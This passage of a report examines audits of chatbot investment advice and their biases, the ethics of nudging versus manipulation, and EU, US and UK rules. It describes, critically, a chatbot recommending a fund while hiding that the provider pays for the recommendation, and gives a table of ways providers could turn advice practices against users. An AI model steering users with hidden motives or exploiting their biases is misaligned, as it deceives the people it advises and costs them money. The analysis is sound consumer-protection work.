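In *Biased echoes*, the audit that the University of St. Gallen summarised, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot how to invest 10,000 dollars. They varied the investor's age (15, 30 or 50) and appetite for risk, and ran each of the 27 combinations ten times. They then compared the resulting portfolios with a global share fund from Vanguard.

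| Risk | Measure | Chatbots | World index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country concentration | Money in US shares | Over 93% | 59% |
| Sector concentration | Money in technology and in consumer goods that sell best in good times | 5 and 8 points more than the fund | – |
| Trend chasing | Money in the three most heavily traded shares of the past three months | Up to 28% | 9% |
| Active investing | Money in single shares or actively managed funds | Over 51% | None |
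| Fees | Yearly fund charges | Significantly higher | 0.07% |

Some of these gaps result from how the comparison was made. The index fund is so cheap that almost any other mix would cost more. The researchers' question also asked for a table of products with their ticker symbols, which encourages a list of company names. The most heavily traded shares are often those of the largest companies, which every broad fund holds. The concentration in US shares is harder to explain this way, because a third more of the money went there than the US share of world markets would justify.

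Over the 18 months to January 2025, the portfolios from ChatGPT and Gemini did about as well as the fund after adjusting for risk, and Copilot's did worse. Technology shares rose strongly in that period, so the test was lenient on portfolios that held too many of them.

The main audit used ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Winder and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old too, and found the same five risks, with more sector concentration and higher fees.

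### A lifetime of following the advice

Most audits use questions that researchers wrote, but real users leave things out and ask in their own way. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 US adults, chosen to resemble the population, to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest.

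The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed the chatbot's advice every year from age 22 to 89. Each year, the simulation picked the messages of a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in them with the simulated person's own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave advice, which a smaller model turned into sums of money. The simulation then drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns.

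One respondent was 23, earned $30,000 and wanted "preferably slow gain". The corresponding simulated person was 22 and earned $29,480. GPT-5.2 suggested saving 15% to 30% of income, building an emergency fund and buying a broad index fund. The smaller model used the midpoint, 22.5%, and calculated savings of $6,633, with $1,000 in safe assets and the rest in shares.

The advice was mostly sound by the standards of life cycle theory, under which people should save while they earn, hold more shares when young and spend their savings in old age. Over 99% of the simulated people invested in shares at some point, and they typically retired with more than a million dollars. By contrast, a third of the real respondents held no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than 10,000 dollars in savings. GPT-5.2 discussed emergency savings or other ready cash in 83% of its replies, although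 only 6% of respondents had mentioned them. It put only 2% to 3% of a typical holder's money into individual shares, far less than the models in Winder's audit, though few respondents had asked for specific products. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

The advice was worse when circumstances changed. After losing a job, the simulated people cut their spending by about half, even when they had savings to draw on. Their portfolios also drifted with the market. If rising prices pushed shares from 60% to 64% of someone's portfolio, the next year's advice left them at 64%, whereas real investors undo about half of such drift. This is probably because GPT-5.2 mostly advised on where to put new savings. A robo-adviser that rebalances automatically avoids this problem.

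The advice also led retired people to spend too little, because it usually kept withdrawals to 4% of savings a year, a popular rule of thumb. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated how patient a person would have to be to choose what GPT-5.2 recommended. The best-fitting yearly discount factor was 1.044, meaning the person would value satisfaction next year 4.4% more than the same satisfaction now, the reverse of present bias. Such advice may protect people who would otherwise save too little, but someone who followed it for life would spend less than they could afford for decades and leave much of the money unspent.

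### How the advice differs between groups

To compare groups, the researchers reran the simulation with messages from one group at a time, keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same. The differences in wealth therefore come from what people wrote and how the model responded.

| Messages written by | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with low financial literacy, compared with high | 46,000 dollars less (4.1%) | 2.4 points less in risky assets |
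| People who had never used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | 100,000 dollars less (5.7%) | Lower saving |
| Women, compared with men | 60,000 dollars less (4.1%) | 3.5 points less in risky assets |

Blumberg (2026) reports in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* that women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan" in their messages and received advice that stressed safe, accessible savings. Men more often wrote "portfolio", "equity" or "crypto" and received more aggressive advice.

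Choukhmane and colleagues also tested whether the model treats women differently when their messages are otherwise identical. They took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Messages written by women led to advice with 0.92 percentage points less in risky assets, whichever label was added. Adding "I am a woman" rather than "I am a man" lowered the share by another 0.54 points, whoever wrote the message, so about a third of the gap in these messages came from the model. The effect is small, $54 in every $10,000, but it would apply to every woman who mentions her gender.

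Less wealth does not necessarily mean worse advice. Shares earn more on average in the simulation, so any group that holds fewer of them ends up poorer. If the women in the survey wanted less risk, the chatbot may have advised them well. The gap for financial literacy is harder to defend, because not knowing the word "equity" is not the same as asking for fewer shares. These figures also assume that people follow the advice every year, which few would do.

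### Professionals and chatbots with the same clients

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite with 190 professional advisers at private banks in Western Europe. The advisers and the models read descriptions of ten invented clients and recommended one of seven portfolios to each, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). In one version, the researchers also told the model to act as one of the human advisers, giving it the adviser's age, gender, experience and personal investments.

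| Adviser | Average portfolio recommended |
|---|---|
| Human professionals | 3.68 |
| GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o with an adviser's profile | 2.81 |
| Gemini with an adviser's profile | 3.02 |
| Gemini | 2.53 |

The chatbots were more cautious in every version. Each step down the scale lowers expected return by about one percentage point a year, so GPT-4o's advice would lower it by about 0.2 points and Gemini's by about 1.2. The paper's figures for the long-run cost are hard to reconcile. The abstract gives a loss of 1% to 7% of wealth after 20 years, while the introduction gives a loss of up to 49,000 for every 100,000 invested.

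Human advisers are not a neutral standard for judging chatbots. Their clients' portfolios resembled their own. An adviser who held 31 percentage points more in shares than average had clients who held about 5 points more. Clients may have sought out like-minded advisers, but Baeckström and Matkovskyy think the advisers projected their own preferences onto clients. Likewise, when Gemini was given an adviser's profile, it recommended the riskiest portfolios more often if that adviser owned risky assets, despite instructions to disregard the adviser's background. GPT-4o did not show this pattern.

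The audits seem to disagree about whether chatbots recommend too much risk, but they measured different things. Winder's team looked at which shares the chatbots chose and found the portfolios too risky. Baeckström and Matkovskyy looked at the overall level of risk for wealthy clients and found the portfolios too cautious. Choukhmane's team compared the advice with what ordinary people own and found that it would move them into more shares. A chatbot could recommend more shares than most people hold, fewer than a private banker would, and too many from one country.

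### Audits of models from 2026

The retest of risk questionnaires by Bakshi and colleagues covers the newest models of any audit here, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When a client's answer about risk changed, the advice changed most for young clients. The recommended share of stocks moved by an average of 20 percentage points between the two answers for clients under 40, compared with 10 points for those aged 60 and over.

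The models' own rules explain much of this. The researchers described each of 100 households to the models 11 times, changing only its willingness to take risks, rated from 0 to 10. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any client, whatever their age or wealth. At 10, they recommended about 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and about 55% for those over 60. Each point on the scale adds, on average, about 8 percentage points in stocks for a young client and 5 for an older one, so the same mistake on the form changes a young client's allocation more.

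Poorer clients also received less stable advice, but mainly because they were younger. Telling the models that they must act in the client's best interest did little to change these results.

*Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026) examined nine leading models' views of Bitcoin. Asked which of eight assets is the most reliable money, the models ranked Bitcoin about fifth. When the question described a crisis, or an AI agent acting on its own, they ranked it near the top. Swapping the assets' properties showed that the rankings depended on what each asset could do, not on its name. Some of the change may be reasonable, since a good asset for a crisis need not be good everyday money. Still, a user who asks about Bitcoin in frightened terms may get a more enthusiastic answer than one who asks calmly.

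### Where the biases come from

The usual explanation for why chatbots recommend American companies more often is the text they learn from. Winder and colleagues suggest that English-language media write more about these companies, but they did not test this explanation by changing the training text. They also asked their questions in English and in dollars, which reasonably suggests an American user.

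Zheng provides stronger evidence. He further trained copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on several thousand invented news stories. The copy trained on good financial news chose the share 59% of the time, and the copy trained on bad news chose it 34% of the time. Restaurant reviews had a smaller effect, with 51% after positive reviews and 42% after negative ones. Only the training text differed between the copies, so it must have caused the gap. The experiment shows that training text can change a model's appetite for risk. But models normally learn from a mixture very different from uniformly cheerful stories, so the experiment doesn't show that training text produced the biases in today's chatbots.

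*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests a related idea by showing models scientific papers that describe loss aversion as a bias and checking whether the models copy the bias anyway. Text in a conversation may affect models differently from text in training, so this evidence is also indirect.

A second explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people rate highly. Bini and colleagues conjecture that it makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. Newer models differ from older ones in size, data and tuning all at once, so comparing generations cannot separate the causes. Auditing one model before and after tuning could isolate the effect of tuning, but none of these studies did that.

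A slant in a chatbot's advice is not always a flaw. De Silva told Blumberg that the models' tendency to encourage saving is unsurprising because so many texts describe how most people save too little.

### Correcting a model's biases

When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory, the models' answers became slightly more rational. Adding useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases.

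Winder and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt that an ordinary investor might type. Adding "I don't want to pay any management fees" did not make ChatGPT's portfolios significantly cheaper, and over 48% of the money still went to single shares or actively managed funds. A broader instruction to avoid "lack of diversification, cluster risks, and active management" ended the excess trend chasing and cut the money in US shares to about 80%, still well above the fund's 59%. It also lowered yearly fees by more than 0.06 percentage points, or about $6 on $10,000. Risk-adjusted returns did not improve.

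The third addition, a wish to invest responsibly, led ChatGPT to hold less in US shares and more in utilities, pick more individual shares and choose costlier funds. But the portfolios scored no higher on average for environmental and social performance.

Investors who know enough to warn a chatbot about cluster risks, or to ask it more detailed questions, probably need its help least. Choukhmane and colleagues wrote a detailed "academic" message that listed the person's full finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser. People who followed the advice smoothed their spending better, and the discount factor fell to a plausible 0.99, but their portfolios still drifted with the market.

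Developers can also adjust a model's internals. In the Bitcoin audit, researchers found an internal feature that changed financial choices when they strengthened or weakened it, though only within limits. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) proposes controlling investment bias through a single neuron.

Removing information can also backfire. When Baeckström and Matkovskyy left out the adviser's profile, Gemini stopped mirroring the adviser's own investments, but its average recommendation fell from 3.02 to 2.53, further from the professionals' advice.

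## Presenting options without exploiting biases

Even an unbiased adviser influences its users, because it has to list the options in some order and make one of them the easiest to choose. To judge whether this influence is acceptable, it helps to ask whether it bypasses the user's reasoning, whether it leaves the user worse off, and whether the user would still endorse the choice after learning how the adviser steered it.

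### Three tests and three cases

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by the reasoning test, and add that rational persuasion involves being open about one's goals as well as giving sound reasons. They treat manipulation as a harm in itself, which they call process harm, even when the attempt fails or happens to turn out well. Outcome harm, which the welfare test identifies, occurs only when the influence changes what a person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests.

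The endorsement test has roots in political philosophy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, borrowed John Rawls's principle that an institution should not use a method it would be unwilling to defend in public. For an adviser, this means that users who learn exactly how a recommendation influenced them should still want to keep their choice.

A savings app might move 100 euros a month into an emergency fund unless the customer switches the transfer off. A pop-up might give the customer ten minutes to claim an interest rate that will still be available next week. A chatbot might recommend a fund because it has no entry charge, without mentioning that the fund's provider pays for the recommendation.

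| Case | Does it bypass reasoning? | Does it leave the user worse off? | Would the user still endorse the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings default | Largely, because it works through inertia | Rarely, but it can hurt people with expensive debt | Probably |
| Urgent pop-up | Yes, because the deadline is false | Depends on the account | Rarely |
| Sponsored fund tip | Partly, because the reason is true but the motive is hidden | Depends on the fund and the user's horizon | Unclear |

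The savings default works because people don't change it, so many customers save without deciding to. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging from manipulation on the grounds that a nudge changes how the options are arranged. That distinction is weak when the arrangement works mainly because people don't think about it.

Most customers with spare income and no savings will gain from the default, but a customer who owes money on a card at 20% will not. If the emergency fund pays 2%, saving 100 euros a month instead of repaying the card costs about 100 euros in the first year. John Beshears and colleagues (2024) found a mild version of this problem among staff whom small British employers had to enrol in pensions automatically. Each month of enrolment added 32 to 38 pounds to the average employee's pension savings and 7 pounds to their unsecured debt.

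Some evidence suggests that defaults would pass the endorsement test. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told people filling in a hypothetical form about end-of-life care that it contained defaults, and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced the answers, so their effect does not depend on secrecy. But people may have kept the default answer out of inertia rather than agreement.

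The pop-up fails the reasoning test outright because its deadline is false. A notice that a tax allowance expires on 5 April may create the same hurry, but that deadline is real and gives the customer a reason to act. The pop-up can still pass the welfare test, because a saver who rushes out of an account that pays no interest is better off. Even so, few savers would be pleased to learn that the countdown restarted for every visitor.

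The sponsored tip is the hardest case. The reason it gives is true, but the chatbot hides its goal, which Akbulut and colleagues require to be open. If the tip is for fund B from the opening example, it costs someone who invests for twenty years about 1,600 euros but saves money for someone who leaves after two. The endorsement test has no clear result here, because a saver who cannot compare two fee schedules has little basis for reassessing the tip.

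None of the three tests is enough on its own. The welfare test permits a lie that happens to help, the reasoning test rules out the savings default, and the endorsement test works only if users understand what they bought. A workable rule is to forbid false reasons and hidden motives in every case. A device that works through inertia is acceptable only if it leaves the people it affects better off and they keep the choice when asked to choose again. Their failure to object is not enough, since that may also be inertia.

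### Steering people towards good outcomes

The case for steering starts with the fact that no presentation is neutral. Someone has to decide what comes first and what happens if the user does nothing, and deciding at random seems perverse when one arrangement would help most people. The sums at stake are large. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the FCA on AI in consumer finance, estimates that British savers hold 300 billion pounds in low-interest accounts. One extra percentage point of interest would earn them 3 billion pounds a year. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, so advice alone will not move much of that money.

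One objection to defaults is that they undermine users' autonomy. Designers often don't know what a particular user wants, so they set defaults for the average user. Even a good outcome is less the user's own if someone else arranged it. People who never have to choose may also never learn how. And users who get used to accepting helpful defaults are easier to exploit when the company's incentives change.

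Much of this dispute depends on how far users differ. Almost everyone who wants a particular index fund wants to pay less for it, so preselecting the cheaper of two equivalent funds imposes very little on them. People differ far more in how much risk they can bear, so preselecting a mix of shares and bonds imposes much more on them.

One compromise is an active choice, in which the form preselects nothing and the person has to pick an option to continue. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) studied a US company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own. Many of the employees who would not have signed up were therefore undecided rather than against the plan. However, an active choice takes the user time and does not help someone who does not know which option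 is right.

### Teaching skills instead

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudging with boosting, which improves people's ability to make their own decisions. A boost needs the person's cooperation. Its effect should last after the teaching stops, whereas a default stops affecting new choices once the designer removes it.

The saver with the two index funds could learn a simple rule for estimating the total charge, multiplying the annual charge by the number of years and adding the entry charge. Over twenty years, this gives 3.5% for fund A and 10% for fund B, close to the exact losses of 3.5% and 9.5%. The rule also correctly shows that fund B is cheaper for someone who leaves after two years, at 1% compared with 1.7% for fund A.

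A similar rule would have identified the better provider in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues. An investor could divide the purchase fee by the amount invested and add the percentage fee charged at the end. For 50 units a round, provider A comes to 2/50 + 9% = 13% and provider B to 6/50 + 3% = 15%, so A is better. For 100 units, the totals are 11% and 9%, so B is better. The rule always picks the better provider in this experiment because the product of the two fees is the same for both providers (2 × 9 = 6 × 3). With other fees, it can pick the wrong provider when the two are nearly equal.

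Evidence on financial education is mixed. Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer (2014) pooled earlier studies and found that it explained only 0.1% of the variation in financial behaviour. Tim Kaiser and colleagues (2022) later pooled 76 randomised experiments and found that it improved both knowledge and behaviour on average. Content also matters. Alejandro Drexler, Greg Fischer and Antoinette Schoar (2014) found that teaching simple rules of thumb improved how small businesses in the Dominican Republic managed their money, while standard accounting lessons had no significant effect.

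A chatbot could teach such a rule at the moment a user needs it, which a classroom cannot do. It could also do the calculation itself, so a user with a loyal chatbot may hardly need the skill. The skill is most valuable when the adviser is not loyal, because customers can still use the rule if a bank suddenly changes a default. Mills recommends a public-interest AI service to build people's financial skills, which would at least mean that the teacher was not also selling them products.

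### Practices and how to abuse them

The table lists eight practices that an adviser can adopt, the bias each addresses and how a provider could turn it against the user.

| Practice | Bias it addresses | Support | How to turn it against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the default from the user's own answers | Inertia | Strong for what people choose, modest for long-run saving | Preselect the most expensive fund or a paid extra |
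| Show returns over the user's own horizon | Myopic loss aversion | Mixed | Start the chart just after a crash |
| Show fees in money over the whole term | Inattention to fees | Moderate | Quote the fee per day and the gain per decade |
| List the cheapest equivalent option first | Picking whatever comes first | Moderate for lists, weak for chats | Sell the top position |
| Warn before a sale in a falling market | Loss aversion | Plausible but barely tested | Warn people who are leaving an expensive fund |
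| Require a cooling-off period before a risky purchase | Present bias | Plausible but little tested for investments | Delay withdrawals and not deposits |
| Say which option earns the adviser more | Too much trust in advice | Mixed | Admit a small commission and omit a large one |
| Make refusing as easy as accepting | Inertia | Strong | Make protections the easiest thing to refuse |

A default should be based on what the adviser knows about the user. A savings app, for example, could first ask about card debt and preselect a monthly transfer only for customers who have none. It would give the reason beside the setting and ask again when the customer's income changes. If the adviser knows nothing relevant and users differ widely, it is safer to set no default and have users choose.

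The adviser should choose the period over which it reports returns before looking at the results. Suppose a fund falls by 30% in one year and gains 12% in each of the next four. It has grown by 10% over five years, but a chart that starts after the fall shows a gain of 57%. The adviser should also show the worst single year beside any long-run figure, because an average hides the risk from someone who may need the money soon.

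A fund with a 0.5% annual fee charges 50 euros in the first year on an investment of 10,000 euros, or 14 cents a day. Both figures are accurate but make the fund look almost free. An automated adviser should show fees and growth over the same period, for the amount the user plans to invest.

**Order.** Heiko Jacobs and Alexander Hillert (2016) found that shares near the top of alphabetical lists trade about 5% to 15% more than those near the bottom, although a company's name is no guide to its prospects. An adviser can sort equivalent funds by total cost and tell consumers that it has done so. In the experiment with sponsored books, simply naming the sponsored ones first in a chat made little difference, so order may matter less in conversation than on a page.

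A useful warning before a panic sale would show the client the date when they expected to need the money and the plan they accepted, then let them sell. It should not promise a recovery, since a share that has fallen by 30% must rise by 43% to get back to its old price. A client who has lost a job and needs cash isn't panicking and should be able to sell without being challenged. Providers that charge a percentage of the balance earn more when clients stay invested, so they have a motive to show the warning to everyone.

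Since October 2023 the FCA has required crypto firms to give first-time customers a 24-hour cooling-off period before they can invest. The wait gives excitement time to fade, but prices move in the meantime. A share fund with a volatility of 20% a year typically moves by about 1.3% in a day, which can help or hurt the buyer. Cooling-off periods therefore suit complex or speculative products better than monthly contributions to an index fund.

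A notice beside the recommendation should name the product the adviser earns money by favouring and give the amount. Most notices disclose less, but telling people exactly what a chatbot was trying to achieve halved its influence on political opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. They add that a company can file a misleading notice, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

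Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) offered Americans a dubious identity-protection service and made it harder for some of them to decline. Mild obstacles more than doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. An app should therefore make its "yes" and "no" buttons the same size, require the same number of taps for each choice, and remember a refusal. It should also avoid wording that shames people for declining, such as "No, I don't care about my retirement."

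### One screen before and after

Suppose the bank from the opening example wants to redesign the page where the saver invests 10,000 euros. As before, that sum, invested in the index, grows to 26,500 euros over twenty years.

| Part of the screen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "Recommended for you: fund B" | "When will you need this money?" |
| Options | Fund B, with other funds behind a link | Both funds, with a note that the cheaper one comes first |
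| Fees | "No entry charge", with the 0.5% annual charge in a footnote | "Fund A costs you about 900 euros over 20 years, and fund B about 2,500" |
| Returns | "Up 14% last year" | "Both funds track the same index. In its worst year it fell by 34%" |
| Deadline | A ten-minute countdown | None |
| The bank's interest | Not mentioned | "We earn more if you choose fund B" |
| Buttons | A large "Invest now" and a small grey "Remind me tomorrow" | "Fund A", "Fund B" and "Not now", all the same size |

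A saver who answers "in two years" would see fund B first. If the index grows by 5% a year, fund A would cost this saver about 190 euros and fund B about 110. The opening question therefore matters more than any change to the layout.

The redesign will make some savers give up, because the app asks them a question instead of offering a single button. In the extreme case, everyone bought fund B before the redesign, and anyone who gives up keeps the 10,000 euros in an account that pays no interest for twenty years. Each saver who moves from fund B to fund A then gains about 1,600 euros, while each one who gives up ends up with about 14,000 euros less than fund B would have given them. Average wealth falls if more than about one saver in ten gives up. The bank should therefore measure how many people leave the page without investing, as well as how many choose the cheaper fund.

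### The dominance screen

Greubel and colleagues propose a rule that does not depend on the user noticing anything. A firm should not recommend a product if another available product offers equivalent benefits and pays at least as much in every outcome, unless the firm documents something about the client that reverses the ranking. The rule should also require the other product to pay strictly more in at least one outcome, because otherwise the firm could not recommend either of two identical products.

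For the two index funds, a bank would run the check in four steps.

1. Ask how much the saver will invest and for how long.
2. Find the products on sale that track the same index.
3. Calculate the share of the index's growth that each one leaves after fees, which is 96.5% for fund A and 90.5% for fund B over twenty years.
4. Block fund B, or record why this client should have it anyway.

No step requires a forecast or a measure of the saver's attitude to risk. The firm would also record its recommendations and the alternatives it considered, so that an auditor could repeat the check. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low customer ratings could trigger an extra review, although bad advice lowered ratings only slightly in their experiment.

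An exception might be legitimate for a client who already owns fund B and would owe tax on a large gain if they switched. Firms could abuse the exception by pasting the same excuse into every file, so an auditor would need to count exceptions as well as read them.

The word "available" leaves a larger loophole. If the bank stops selling fund A, fund B passes the check. A stricter check would compare each product with the whole market, but the bank would then have to track rivals' prices and perhaps send customers elsewhere.

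The bank can get around "equivalent" just as easily. Suppose it launches a fund C that tracks the same index except for one company and charges 1.5% a year. Fund C could beat fund A in the unlikely event that the missing company collapses and drags the index down, so it is not dominated. Catching fund C requires judging how likely that event is, and the check loses the clarity that makes it attractive.

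Most costly mistakes also involve no dominated product. Keeping everything in cash for thirty years passes the screen because shares might fall over that period. Putting 90% of a portfolio in one country also passes, as does choosing a risky fund for money that a client needs next spring. The screen removes only a narrow class of indefensible advice, so the other practices are needed for the rest.

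### The law in the European Union

Article 5 is the part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, that comes closest to this subject. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but does not list ordinary inertia or inattention to fees.

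The Act probably wouldn't cover the sponsored fund tip, because the tip gives a true reason and costs the saver an average of 80 euros a year, which a court might not consider significant. A million such savers would together lose 1.6 billion euros over twenty years. Akbulut and colleagues also argue that small harms add up, and their experiments deliberately count harm below the Act's threshold.

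The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The regulation adds two bans to Article 5, on sexual images of people made without their consent and on child abuse material (Council of the EU, 2026). Neither ban concerns financial steering, and both have applied since 2 December, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

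Since August, Article 50 has required companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The amendment gave companies with systems already on the market four more months to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay does not apply to the chatbot disclosure duty. That duty covers general-purpose chatbots, but it does not require companies to reveal who pays for a recommendation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor.

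The Act also leaves investment advice off its list of high-risk uses, which carry heavier duties, and the amendment postponed those duties to December 2027. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over chatbots whose provider built the underlying model. A bank's chatbot that runs on another company's model generally stays under national supervision.

MiFID II, the EU law on investment services, gives much more direct protection. According to Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot that uses a person's circumstances to recommend buying a particular fund generally gives investment advice under this law. The firm must then act in the client's best interests, manage its conflicts of interest, check that the product is suitable and consider whether an equivalent product would also suit the client. It must also disclose costs as a sum of money as well as a percentage.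 MiFID II prohibits paying staff to recommend one product when another would better meet the client's needs, and Greubel and colleagues want regulators to confirm that a comparable limit applies to an AI's instructions.

Recommending a provider without naming a fund, as in "open an account with this broker," may not count as investment advice and so could fall outside MiFID II. The law also regulates firms that offer investment services as a business, and it is unsettled whether that includes an AI company with a general-purpose chatbot. Bank accounts and credit cards generally fall outside MiFID II, whoever recommends them.

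General consumer law restricts some ways of exploiting biases. EU law bans false claims that an offer will end soon, including in urgent pop-ups, whether or not AI is involved. It also requires companies to disclose payments for a higher place in search results, though it is less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a search result. Since June 2026, further EU rules have restricted manipulative designs in online financial sales, such as making a contract harder to end than to start. These rules apply to the seller, so they largely don't cover a chatbot that only recommends products.

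### The law in the United States

US rules depend on the kind of firm, not on whether software gives the advice. Investment advisers, including robo-advisers, owe clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the client's interests first. Stockbrokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to weigh costs and reasonably available alternatives. Disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough to comply with the regulation. Greubel and colleagues cite the SEC's position that a broker may not recommend the more expensive of two products if everything else is equal. This is close to a dominance screen, although the SEC does not require firms to run one automatically.

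In July 2023, the SEC proposed that brokers and advisers identify conflicts of interest in any technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect; disclosing it would not have been enough. A trading app that learned which notifications made customers trade most would have been an obvious target. Critics objected that the proposal's definition of technology was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and said that any future rule would require a new proposal.

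The proposal would not have covered general-purpose chatbots anyway, because it applied only to brokers and registered advisers. It is harder to say whether an AI company is itself an investment adviser. The law covers people in the business of giving advice about securities for pay, but the Supreme Court held in 1985 that it does not cover publishers of impersonal advice. A chatbot tailors its answers to one person, so that exception fits it badly, but its company sells a general service rather than advice on securities. Advice about credit cards or savings accounts involves no securities, so neither the fiduciary duty nor Regulation Best Interest would cover the card recommendations that OpenAI plans. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against deceptive practices, but bad advice is not always deceptive.

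### The law in the United Kingdom

The UK's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. Products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and firms must communicate so that people can make informed decisions. The Duty addresses biases more directly than the other rules described here. The FCA's examples of bad faith include exploiting a customer's behavioural biases to create demand for a product. Mills expects firms to find the Duty harder to apply as AI takes more decisions. When a system makes thousands of small choices for a customer, consent given once may not be enough, and the customer may lose money before noticing.

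Targeted support, a new service between general guidance and full advice, lets a firm suggest a product to a group of customers with similar characteristics, such as a share fund for people in their thirties who hold large sums in cash. According to its *Advice Guidance Boundary Review*, the FCA confirmed the rules in February 2026, and only authorised firms may offer the service. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that it covers only investments and pensions and was expected to start on 6 April 2026. *Targeted support*, a summary by the law firm CMS, sets out the main conditions. A firm must have reasonable grounds to expect that the suggestion will put the group in a better position than no support would. It must also stop if it knows, or should know, that the suggestion may not suit the individual, for instance because the customer has mentioned a large card debt.

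Firms may not define these groups so narrowly that the result resembles individual advice. A general-purpose chatbot faces no such limit, so it can give more personal answers than a bank can, with fewer obligations to the user. Mills reports that regulated firms complain about this. His review divides the use of AI into five levels, from a simple tool to a system that acts by itself. It finds that the boundary of FCA regulation first comes under pressure where the AI recommends and the human decides, which is how a chatbot adviser works. Mills also warns that paid placement and referral fees could become established outside the boundary before regulators respond.

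Users bear the consequences when AI advice goes wrong, but 32% of respondents to the FCA's survey of young investors wrongly thought that they could get compensation or help from the ombudsman. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the solicitor Fatchett (2026) disputes the FCA's view that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice, though he accepts that there are real legal complications.

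The Mills review asked the FCA to consider within three to six months whether regulation should extend to general-purpose models, according to *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* (Scottish Financial News). The Treasury sets the boundary of regulation, so the FCA could only recommend a change, and in October 2026 it showed little interest in one. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that the FCA called on AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' advice. Three days later, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) quoted the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, as saying that it would not press for new legislation. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports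 that in a November statement on AI agents that act for customers, the FCA told firms to communicate transparently.

A disclaimer about a model's limits is like the label that identifies a chatbot as an AI, which had no detectable effect on the chatbot's influence. Users can't learn from either one which product the chatbot favours, or why.
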